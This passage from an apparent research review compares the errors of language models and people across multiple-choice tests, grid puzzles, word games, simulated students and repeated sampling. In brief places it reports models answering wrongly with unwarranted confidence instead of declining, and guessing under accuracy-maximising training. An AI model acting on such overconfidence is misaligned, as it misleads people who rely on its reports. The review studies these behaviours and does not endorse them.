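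Liu and colleagues also report an alignment score, which is the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer divided by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. In their example, the three wrong answers attracted 30, 20 and 15 per cent of students, so a model scores 1 for choosing the first, 0.67 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Picking among them at random would give an average of (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.72, so a score that high doesn't by itself show agreement with students. A student drawn at random from the 65 per cent who got the question wrong would have picked the most popular wrong answer 46 per cent of the time (30/65) and would average 0.78. The models scored 0.73 to 0.80 with letters and 0.65 to 0.69 with full texts.

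The study gives neither of these baselines for its real questions, but its figures allow a rough estimate. With full texts, the smallest Qwen model spread its errors fairly evenly over the three distractors (39, 32 and 29 per cent) and scored 0.65, so a random guesser would probably score a little over 0.6. A guesser's score is a third of the sum of the three ratios, so the ratios must add up to about 1.85 on a typical question. The favourite distractor would then account for roughly 54 per cent (1/1.85) of the students' wrong answers. This assumes that students spread their choices in much the same way on the questions the model misses as on the others.

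If the estimate is about right, a model that answers by letter and gets a question wrong picks the students' favourite distractor about as often as another erring student would, and much more often than the 33 per cent expected from guessing. That is a real likeness, but several things other than a shared misunderstanding could contribute to it. One is the position of the options, because the study did not rotate them. *ADAGE* (2026), which presents a test of analogical reasoning, reports that a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, chose option D 89.6 per cent of the time. A model with such a habit will agree with students whenever their favourite distractor is in the position it usually picks. The stronger models also erred on fewer questions (435 for the largest Qwen model against 1,781 for the smallest), and those questions may have had more tempting distractors.

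The lower figures for full texts are also an imperfect baseline. Liu and colleagues point out that students compare the options with one another, which a model can do only if it sees them all. The probability a model assigns to a text also depends on how naturally the text is worded, regardless of whether it is a tempting answer.

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) gave 18 models 549 questions from a US national school assessment and 504 reading questions for learners of English. To control for position, they presented each question four times so that every option appeared once in every position. The larger models put nearly all their probability on one option, so the researchers also flattened the probabilities to fit the students' answers as closely as possible. They tuned this on the same data they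 used for the test, so the results are a best case for how closely the models match students.

They then compared the models with a simple baseline that gives the right answer a fixed probability and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this, and only on one set of intermediate reading questions. Generally, the models' preferences among the wrong options did not help predict students' answers any better than knowing the right answer did.

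These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A model might rank the distractors slightly better than chance but misjudge their popularity so badly that an equal split fits the students' choices better. The questions also covered different subjects. Säuberli and colleagues used reading, history and economics, while over half of the questions in the other study were in mathematics, physics and biology. Mathematics in particular has many mal-rules that each lead to a specific wrong answer. In both studies, instruction-tuned models came slightly closer to students than base models did, the reverse of what Binz and colleagues found across psychology experiments.

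### Everyday situations

Some errors that people and models share come from how a problem is worded. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short descriptions of everyday events and asked them to fill a blank with one of two words. When the soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove, nearly everyone said the soup got warmer, and so did the models. When the soup was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, the right answer was "colder", but people and models often got this wrong.

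People were right 71 per cent of the time, and gemma-4-12b, the model that matched them best, was right 61 per cent of the time. Across 22 groups of questions, its preference for the right word had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. The more accurate models, including DeepSeek-R1 at 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 87 per cent, matched people less well.

Inattention alone doesn't explain the human errors. When a second group of 70 people saw questions they had already got wrong, they tended to give the same answer again, and some defended it. But each question had only one wrong answer, so anyone who erred had to choose it. The study therefore shows that people and models failed on similar questions, but not whether they would have made the same errors if free to answer in their own words. Some of the similarity may also come from people and models reading odd sentences in the same way.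 For example, a reader expects a story about soup and a stove to end with hot soup.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for a cause inside the models. They identified units that responded to the specific content of a problem, such as whether it mentioned Chicago or a painting, and others that responded to its abstract structure. Disrupting the content units reduced the match with people more than disrupting the structure units did. They take this as a sign that people also rely on content, but nobody can run the same experiment on a human brain.

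### Reconstructing the rule behind a wrong answer

A multiple-choice test can only reveal errors that the examiner thought of. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead used open-answer puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

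In one puzzle, the rule is to paint every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer was to paint the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

To find such rules automatically, the researchers looked for small changes to a correct procedure, as Brown and colleagues had done with arithmetic:

1. They start with a reference program that carries out the correct rule. It is written in a small programming language with 160 basic operations, such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour.
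2. They give a language model the puzzle, the reference program and one wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They collect 15 proposals, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines.
3. Software makes the changes and deletes any lines that no longer affect the result.
4. The software runs each altered program on the test grid and keeps it only if it reproduces the wrong answer. In grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.

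In the example, the line that selects the least common shape changes to select the rightmost shape. The last step guards against explanations that sound plausible but don't produce the answer. It can't prove that a person followed the rule. For a typical wrong answer, the method found two different programs that produced it.

LeGris and colleagues applied this method to existing answers from more than 1,700 people and to new answers from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. The strongest models now solve nearly all these puzzles, so they leave few errors to study. The method reproduced 49 per cent of people's wrong attempts and 51 to 63 per cent of the models'.

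Both people and models tended to use rules that were too simple. On the puzzles with hand-written reference programs, the programs that reproduced people's errors were on average 19.1 per cent shorter than the reference. Some of this comes from the method, which can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers also had it reproduce correct answers. Those programs were 5.2 per cent shorter, which leaves 13.9 percentage points due to the errors themselves. The models' rules also became simpler as their reasoning effort fell:

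| Solver | Puzzles solved | Extra shortening in programs for errors | Errors from using the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 points | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9 points | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6 points | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3 points | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3 points | 42.6% |

The human and model figures do not come from exactly the same puzzles and attempts, so small differences between them mean little. Every solver's most common type of error, shown in the last column, was to apply the right operation but base it on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how common it is. Among people, another 11.9 per cent of the reproduced errors left out part of the procedure, 10.8 per cent applied the wrong kind of transformation, and 22.3 per cent fitted no category.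 A language model sorted the errors into these categories. When the researchers tested the whole method on errors they had planted, it found the right category about three times in four.

People and models also settled for rules that explained only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for 20.9 per cent of people's reproduced errors, 20.2 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's at low effort, and 40.0 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's. People's partial rules fitted the first examples on the screen more often than the last, as if they had found a rule early and stopped checking. Among the models, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort clearly showed this pattern. LeGris and colleagues note that puzzle designers may put the simpler examples first, which would produce the pattern anyway.

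The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from the altered programs whether a person or a model had made an error. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. On the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people do, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. Models were more likely to insert arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring.

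The errors could still differ even though the classifiers scored near chance. The classifiers' only input was how often each operation had been added or removed, and a person comparing the grids might notice differences that these counts don't capture. The sample was also small, with 144 errors from people and 112 from Qwen3.5-27B on the puzzles used for scoring.

People and models were much less alike in which puzzles they failed. Success rates on individual puzzles had a rank correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model configuration, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the configurations. Three of the four configurations are the same model, so some of their agreement is unsurprising. Even so, the puzzles people fail are a poor guide to the ones these models fail, although the models' wrong rules might resemble people's.

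The study provides almost no evidence about slips. Before the analysis, the researchers removed answers to larger puzzles that were within two cells of the correct one, because these were probably mis-clicks. They also removed blank grids and copies of the grids on display. In all, they removed 15.6 per cent of people's distinct wrong answers. The method then failed to reproduce about half of the remaining errors. Because it can replace lines but not add them, it will tend to miss rules that are more complicated than the correct one. If models overcomplicate puzzles in ways that people don't, much of the difference would be among the errors it missed.

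### Similar totals, different errors

A model can closely match people on overall difficulty and still make different errors, as a comparison with stroke patients shows. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares 88 people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, with LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes both images and text. The patients and the model named the same 175 pictures. To make the model fail, the researchers added random noise to its parameters, varying the amount and location over about 37 million attempts.

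Pictures that were hard for the patients, such as those of stethoscopes and microscopes, tended to be hard for the damaged model too. The rank correlation was 0.50, compared with 0.13 without the noise. For each picture, the researchers also compared how often the patients and the model gave each type of response, including correct answers. The average similarity was 0.88, where 1 means identical proportions.

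But the patients' most common type of error on each picture, leaving aside failures to respond, never matched the model's. Patients often make errors of sound, such as saying "mat" for "cat", whereas the model learned from text and has no stage at which it assembles the sounds of a word. As the researchers had predicted, the pictures that led patients to say a similar-sounding word were not the ones that led the model to do so (a correlation of 0.11, not significant). The same was true of invented words that sound nothing like the right one (0.08).

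The result is a reason to read the other comparisons with caution, even though patients with aphasia are neither novices nor tired and ordinary models do not run with noise in their parameters. Yang and colleagues add that the opposite can also happen, since a model could make each type of error exactly as often as a patient does but on entirely different pictures.

### Producing student errors on request

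Tutoring companies and teacher trainers want models to play students, so several groups have tested whether models can make a student's mistake when asked. This is a different ability from making the mistake unprompted, because someone who isn't a beginner can imitate one, and a beginner may be unable to describe what they are doing wrong.

*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 mal-rules from education research into programs that generate a student's wrong answers. For example, one student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13 by taking the root of each term separately. The model then has to predict this student's answer for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The student would say 11, while the correct answer is about 8.5.

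Nine models solved 66 per cent of the problems correctly. When they saw one of the student's errors and had to predict the student's answer to a differently worded problem, they were right 40 per cent of the time, or 46 per cent if they also saw the student's working. They did worst, at 32 per cent, when the prompt described the mal-rule and told them to apply it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a description does not specify exactly where to apply the faulty step, and that training pushes models towards correcting errors instead of repeating them. The average was 56 per cent on problems of the same form as the example, so part of the difficulty was recognising the same faulty step in a new problem. Human tutors might find this hard too, but the study did not test any.

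Models are not good at predicting which errors are common. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students to school mathematics problems. They asked four models which wrong option students choose most often. The best model was right 47.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.8 per cent for guessing, and the worst, a reasoning version of Qwen, was right 20.5 per cent of the time. When the models had to pick the option that students choose least often, they scored 15 points below chance. Given a student's record, they also tended to predict that the student would answer correctly. Llama-3.3-70B predicted the outcome correctly for 85.4 per cent of the problems a student got right but only 12.6 per cent of those the student got wrong.

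Models also write different wrong answers than people do. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared the wrong options that several models wrote for the same questions, and found that they resembled one another but mostly did not resemble the ones people had written.

Even a model that reproduces a student's mistake may not keep to it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven models to play a student who had given a particular wrong answer. For example, a student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 63 for 82 − 25. A simulated teacher then addressed the misunderstanding behind the answer, addressed a different one, or just said that the answer was wrong. The researchers reasoned that a convincing student should change to the correct answer mainly in the first case.

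The models changed their answers after all three kinds of feedback. On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the correct answer 96 per cent of the time after relevant feedback, 94 per cent after irrelevant feedback and 93 per cent when told only that its answer was wrong. The weaker Llama-3.1-8B was only slightly more selective, at 73, 68 and 59 per cent. Several models could coherently explain the faulty reasoning, but after any criticism they solved the problem again and got it right. A pupil with a mal-rule, or faulty procedure, can't do this because they know no other procedure.

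The experiment somewhat exaggerates the failure. The prompt gave the models the student's wrong answer but not the misunderstanding behind it, so they had to infer it. The experiment also had no real students for comparison, and some children would surely change their answer if a teacher told them it was wrong, even if few would reach the correct one. VanLehn's pupils switched from one mal-rule to another even without feedback.

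Training can make models imitate students more accurately. Do and colleagues trained two small models on examples of students who changed their minds only after relevant feedback. This increased the gap between the models' response to relevant feedback and their average response to the other two kinds by 9 to 56 percentage points. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, found that training on artificial examples of faulty reasoning made models better at simulating students' wrong answers and at identifying the misunderstandings behind them.

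## Whether models fail on the tasks people find hard

A manager can catch a recruit's errors by reading the hard parts of the work twice, even without knowing which errors to expect. This habit works on a model's output only if the model fails more often on tasks that people find hard. In LeGris and colleagues' grid puzzles, this tendency was weak. The rank correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was about 0.3, where 1 means that the puzzles fall in the same order for both and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Still, if models' errors came at random, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, the correlation should have been about 0.

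### The models of 2023

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared successive versions of three families of models: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by an international group of researchers. They tested both base and post-trained models on adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, geography, science, and transforming information, such as rewriting a date in another format.

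To measure how hard the questions were for people, the researchers had people answer similar ones. According to Sokolov's *Chatbots are evolving, becoming more sophisticated*, a question counted as easy if most people could answer it and hard if most could not. An easy anagram has three letters, while one of the hardest was "entrepreneurialism". The researchers then sorted the models' answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and evasions).

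The models did better on questions that people found easy, but they made errors at every level of difficulty. According to Futurism, no LLaMA model reached 60 per cent even on the easiest questions. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) gives the example of models that seem able to add 50-digit numbers but get 3913 + 92 wrong.

Accounts differ on where the later models improved. In the Universitat Politècnica de València's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Fernando Martínez Plumed says the most recent models had improved on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Sokolov writes that the gains over the whole series were mainly on easy questions. The two may be comparing different versions.

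Early models avoided most questions, easy or hard. Later ones nearly always answered, and on hard questions wrong answers largely replaced refusals. Correct answers to hard science questions were about as frequent as they would be with random guessing. The title's claim that models became "less reliable" depends on counting a wrong answer as worse than no answer. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, said in Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* that answering almost everything means "more correct, but also more incorrect". The earlier models' refusals were not much use as a warning either, because those models did not avoid hard questions more than easy ones.

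The researchers also tested whether people could catch the errors. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and marked the answer correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They caught most errors in addition and anagrams, at all levels of difficulty, but missed most errors in geography and science. Futurism reports that, overall, participants misjudged the answers 10 to 40 per cent of the time.

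A problem that is hard to solve can be easy to check. Few people can unscramble "entrepreneurialism", but anyone can check a proposed answer by comparing its letters with the puzzle's. To check a geography answer, a person has to know the fact or look it up. Josep Curto, one of the outside experts in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), notes that the participants were not specialists. The experiment therefore measured how well ordinary users catch errors, and a geographer would presumably have caught more.

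The study was out of date by the time it appeared. Pablo Haya Coll, another of those experts, pointed out that its models dated from 2023, and found that OpenAI's newer o1-preview did much better on the paper's own examples. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues replied to such doubts with a collection of examples from newer models. In these, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" as "electroluminescence", but "myyum" as "mummy" instead of "yummy". "Mummy" isn't even an anagram of "myyum". The example is striking, but the researchers picked it by hand, and a model that is right 95 per cent of the time on both hard and easy anagrams would also produce plenty of such pairs.

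### Word puzzles with human scores

Later studies have better data on what people find hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters. Each word must have at least four letters and include one particular letter, and letters may repeat. The researchers gave 58 puzzles to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five sizes of the open model Qwen3, in 39 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning they allowed. The share of 10,000 solvers who had found each word came from the newspaper's site.

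Models tended to miss the words people found hard, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini found the most words and also matched people best. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday stories, by contrast, the more accurate models matched people less well. Longer words were harder for both people and models, but more so for the models. From four-letter words to words of seven or more letters, people's success fell by a factor of 1.3, while the models' fell by factors of 1.5 to more than 71.

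Models often missed words that were among the easiest for people. On average, 91 per cent of solvers found "data", but the models missed it 94 per cent of the time. "Papa", "illicit" and "annotation" show the same pattern. These figures pool all 39 configurations, 30 of which were Qwen3 models that found few words overall. The nine Claude and GPT configurations were stronger, but they also missed "data" often. The word was in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations made 195 attempts at it, of which about 12 succeeded. Even if all 12 successes came from the Claude and GPT configurations, they would still have missed the word in about 73 per cent of their 45 attempts.

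Tuck and Verma suggest, but did not test, that unusual letter patterns make a word improbable to a model when no sentence leads up to it. They also ran the Qwen3 models with a setting that penalises repeated tokens, which may have suppressed words such as "papa" and "nana". Human solvers could consult hints about how the remaining words began, so some words may look easier than they are.

Puzzle difficulty correlated more strongly between models (0.457 on average) than between any model and people. This comparison is shaky because the correlations between models are based on whole puzzles, while those between models and people are based on single words. Averaging over the about 47 words in a puzzle reduces noise, which tends to raise a correlation. LeGris and colleagues provide firmer evidence of the same pattern because they compared people and models on the same puzzles throughout.

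*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, November 2026) reports results on 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. One puzzle describes a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog, and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, the drink's name and the Dutch for "lawyer". Nine native speakers supplied three answers to each puzzle, and 54 per cent of these were right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 88.8 per cent, and the best open model, Gemma 3 27B, scored 39.3 per cent.

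The three speakers largely found the same puzzles hard. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed about 19 puzzles and all three would have solved about 31. In fact, all three failed 43 and all three solved 57. The models also tended to do better on puzzles that more people had solved. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because both models and people were more likely to find answers that appeared more often in Dutch news text (the correlation was 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people).

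But Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles that all three people had missed, so their failures did not reliably predict Sol's. Van Noord and Voors examined these puzzles and found no single reason for the difference. The panel was small, and a fourth person might have solved some of them too.

### Error rates and error counts

The Dutch results also show that models can be more likely to make errors on puzzles people find harder and still make many errors on easy ones. The table gives each model's accuracy in the four groups of puzzles and the implied number of errors.

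| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B accuracy | Gemma 3 27B errors | GPT-5.6 Sol accuracy | GPT-5.6 Sol errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 21.3% | 33.8 | 72.5% | 11.8 |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 31.3 | 90.4% | 4.5 |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 31.0 | 93.4% | 3.5 |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 25.2 | 95.3% | 2.7 |

Gemma's accuracy more than doubles from the first row to the last, so how hard people find a puzzle clearly matters. But 46 per cent of its errors are on puzzles that at least two of the three people solved, because it makes errors at a high rate in every group and the easier groups contain more puzzles.

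Sol's errors are more concentrated on the hardest puzzles. It fails 27.5 per cent of the puzzles in the first group and 4.7 per cent in the last, a nearly sixfold difference. But these puzzles were chosen to be challenging, and ordinary work contains a larger share of easy tasks. Suppose a batch of 1,000 puzzles had 900 like those in the last group and 100 like those in the first. Sol would make about 42 errors on the easy puzzles and 28 on the hard ones. A reviewer who checked only the hard puzzles would find errors quickly but miss about 60 per cent of them.

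The same arithmetic applies to people. A competent bookkeeper copies thousands of figures for every difficult judgement, so most of the bookkeeper's errors may well be on easy work, even if each judgement is far more likely to be wrong than each copied figure. Errors on easy tasks therefore don't by themselves distinguish models from people. The comparison depends on how high the error rate on those tasks is, and whether the tasks are easy for the model too.

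### Elementary failures in the strongest models

Strong models still have error rates well above zero on some tasks that are trivial for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, released on 24 November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, in families of four similar prompts. One prompt shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Models of this generation nevertheless do well in programming contests and contribute to mathematical research.

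The top five models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. They solved at least one prompt in every family, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8 per cent of families. That is roughly what scattered errors would produce. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four prompts right 88.5 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). If all its errors fell in the same few families, the figure would stay close to 97 per cent. A reviewer therefore can't list a few elementary tasks to distrust.

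However, 73 per cent of wrong answers across all the models were in the same broad area, visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts partly for how shocking a failure would be, so the error rates don't apply to easy tasks in general.

Models can do far worse on visual tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has five items for each of 17 tasks, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a picture. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 per cent. Newer versions of both models are now out and may do better. The six models also succeeded on largely different items, so one model's results would have predicted another's poorly.

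Researchers often call such a profile "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the word for errors that are local and hard to foresee, where a model answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. The visual failures, however, are easier to predict, because GPT-5.5 got every item wrong in 11 of the 17 tasks. Like people, the model has limits, but some of the tasks it fails are ones any adult can manage.

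With professional text, models' errors can fall closer to where a person would expect them. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), the models answered nearly all the questions correctly. Their remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian reasoning about probabilities or dealt with changing scientific knowledge. Many people find probability hard too, so a reviewer might well have guessed the first of these areas. On the hardest questions, different models gave identical wrong answers, so a second model would not always have caught the first one's error.

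### Signs of ignorance

Schneier and Sanders also argue that people, unlike models, tend to admit ignorance. Lexin Zhou likewise says in the Universitat Politècnica de València release that people hold back on problems beyond their ability, while models do not decline to answer more often as questions get harder.

The Dutch puzzles allow a small comparison. The best of the people who attempted all 200 failed on 78, and left 47 of those (60 per cent) blank because no word seemed good enough. In one run, Sol failed on 25, giving a wrong word for 18 and no answer for the other 7 (28 per cent). A blank is useful to a reviewer whatever the reason for it, because it shows that the puzzle wasn't solved. Sol's blanks had a different origin from the person's, however. According to van Noord and Voors, the models mostly went round the same candidate words until they ran out of tokens. The prompt also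 asked for only the answer word, which did little to encourage them to decline.

A person who can't think of any word will almost certainly notice, but people are much less cautious when they already have a plausible answer in front of them. Zhou and colleagues' checkers could say that they were unsure, and according to the press release they could tell which questions were hard, yet they still often accepted wrong answers to those questions. They were working at the edge of their knowledge, and they showed the overconfidence that the researchers criticised in models. A pupil with a mal-rule is in a similar position.

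Psychologists call someone well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence are right. In the experiment that Trent Cash describes in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, both people and models overestimated their scores beforehand, so neither was well calibrated. Afterwards, people corrected their estimates somewhat. Cash gives the example of someone who expects 18 right answers, gets 15, and then estimates about 16. The models did not make this correction, and if anything became more overconfident. The experiment dates from 2025, however, and the models have changed since.

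Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes Gemini models as tending to answer more questions, GPT models as making fewer errors, and Claude models as the most cautious overall. Which model ranks higher can depend on whether the test scores correct answers as a share of all questions or only of those attempted. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another answers 80 and gets 65 right. The first has the higher overall accuracy (70 per cent against 65), but the second is right on 81 per cent of the questions it attempts and gives 15 wrong answers instead of 30. A model trained to maximise overall accuracy will therefore learn to guess rather than decline.

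Readers may not be able to tell from an answer's wording that it is wrong, either. UC Irvine (2025) reported that models did not by default indicate how confident they were. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) described false but convincing answers as a greater problem than obvious inventions, which readers catch easily.

A model that doesn't say "I don't know" when it should can be partly corrected from outside. Moros-Daval proposes estimating a model's confidence, either from its answers alone or from its internal probabilities, and replacing any answer below a threshold, such as 80 per cent, with "I don't know". Earlier methods of this kind aimed to raise overall accuracy, which they can do by filtering out hard questions while leaving errors on easy ones. Moros-Daval therefore wants to account for how hard people find each question, so that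 on easy ones a user gets either a correct answer or "I don't know". This requires good confidence estimates on easy questions. If a model is as confident that "myyum" spells "mummy" as it is of its correct answers, no threshold will remove that error without removing correct answers too.

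## Whether a model's error is a slip or a misconception

A pharmacist can't tell from one prescription with the wrong dose whether the physician made a slip or has a false belief, but could probably tell from ten, because a physician with a false belief would write the same wrong dose every time. This test is easier to run on a language model than on a person, because a model given a fresh context for each attempt has no record of its earlier answers.

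Repeating a task doesn't always show whether an error is a slip or a misconception, even with people. VanLehn's pupils kept the same gap in their knowledge but worked around it with different mal-rules, so their wrong answers changed although they had made no slip. A strong habit can also make a driver repeat the same slip at the same corner week after week. Changing the task helps in such cases. A pupil who can't borrow from a zero will struggle with any subtraction that requires it, while the driver who forgot the fish would have had no trouble reaching a shop in another part of town.

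In a slip, a person intends to give the right answer but gives a wrong one. A model that gives Sydney a 4 per cent probability of being the capital of Australia will name Sydney at unpredictable moments, much as a person might slip, but it has no obvious separate intention to say Canberra. Its error comes from the probabilities it learned, not from distraction. A reasoning model that works out the right answer and then writes down a different one would come closer to making a slip.

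### Repeating the question

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how far single attempts scatter around that average. The researchers calculated the share of the total error over all questions that was variance, which they call "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same error every time, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

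Suppose a question has four options and B is right. Write each attempt as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is (0, 1, 0, 0). An attempt's error is the sum of its squared differences from the right answer, which is 0 for a correct attempt and 2 for a wrong one. If ten attempts all choose C, their average is (0, 0, 1, 0), so the squared bias is 2 and the variance is 0. If four choose A, three choose C and three choose D, the average is (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.3). The squared bias is 0.4² + 1² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 1.34, and the remaining 0.66 is variance.

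| Ten attempts (B is right) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, C three, D three | 2.00 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 33% |
| B six times, C four | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| B six times, A two, C one, D one | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 73% |

In the third row, the model's only wrong answer is C, yet variance makes up 60 per cent of the total. A high variance share can therefore mean that the model's wrong answers vary, or just that it is often right. The example uses the Brier score, the simplest of the three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. Their main version compares probability distributions instead, but all three gave similar results.

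The researchers tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general knowledge questions, the worked examples in the prompt changed with each attempt, so some of the variation came from the prompt.

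On every kind of task, variance made up more of the error when the models used more reasoning tokens or, for software repairs, took more actions. In one safety example, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt. Model size had a less regular effect. Variance made up a smaller share of the error for larger Qwen3 models on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones the share stayed level or rose with size, and that trend was noisy.

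Critics point out that variance's share of a model's error doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 has a variance share of 99.9 per cent, but it is hardly ever wrong. Hägele and colleagues reply that they deliberately separated the kind of error from its frequency because they wanted to know what errors look like when they occur. That is a reasonable aim, but a reviewer needs both the error rate, to know how much error there is, and the variance share, to estimate how much of it a second attempt might expose.

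Critics also doubt that the experiments isolate the effect of length, since models reason for longer on harder questions. The researchers controlled for difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a much higher variance share, although accuracy was about the same. But a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could be made for any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers whichever model produced them, and the experiment does not rule this out.

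When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also suggests that length itself is not the cause. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that several answers seem plausible to the model, as hesitation might be in a person. This comparison is untested because the researchers gave none of these questions to people.

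Averaging many of o4-mini's attempts at the science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change the bias. Schneier and Sanders advise asking a model the same question repeatedly, which should therefore help with errors that vary between attempts but not with errors that the model repeats.

### Errors that survive repetition

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the repeated errors directly. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Whenever a model's most probable answer was wrong, they drew 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 16 meant the same thing. This rule is strict, since one different answer moves an error into the other group. But their sampling setting favoured the more probable tokens, which makes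 repetition more likely.

Larger models made far fewer varying errors but made repeated errors about as often or slightly more often, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their errors. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. Their seemingly conflicting result was for the hardest questions, whereas Tan and colleagues used short factual questions that need little reasoning.

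An error that a model repeats 16 times looks like a misconception, and Tan and colleagues suggest that some of these errors may come from false beliefs common in the training text. They did not test this, and one of their results suggests it is not the main cause. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. If widespread human misconceptions were the main cause, the two models should have shared more errors, although the larger model may have learned to avoid some. The errors persist as a pupil's mal-rule does, but many seem to be specific to one model.

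### Adding an irrelevant passage

Unlike a pupil with a mal-rule, a model can fail on a problem it is able to solve if the problem contains irrelevant information. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. The problems were typically 226 words long and the added passages 37. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request for an explanation, five times each.

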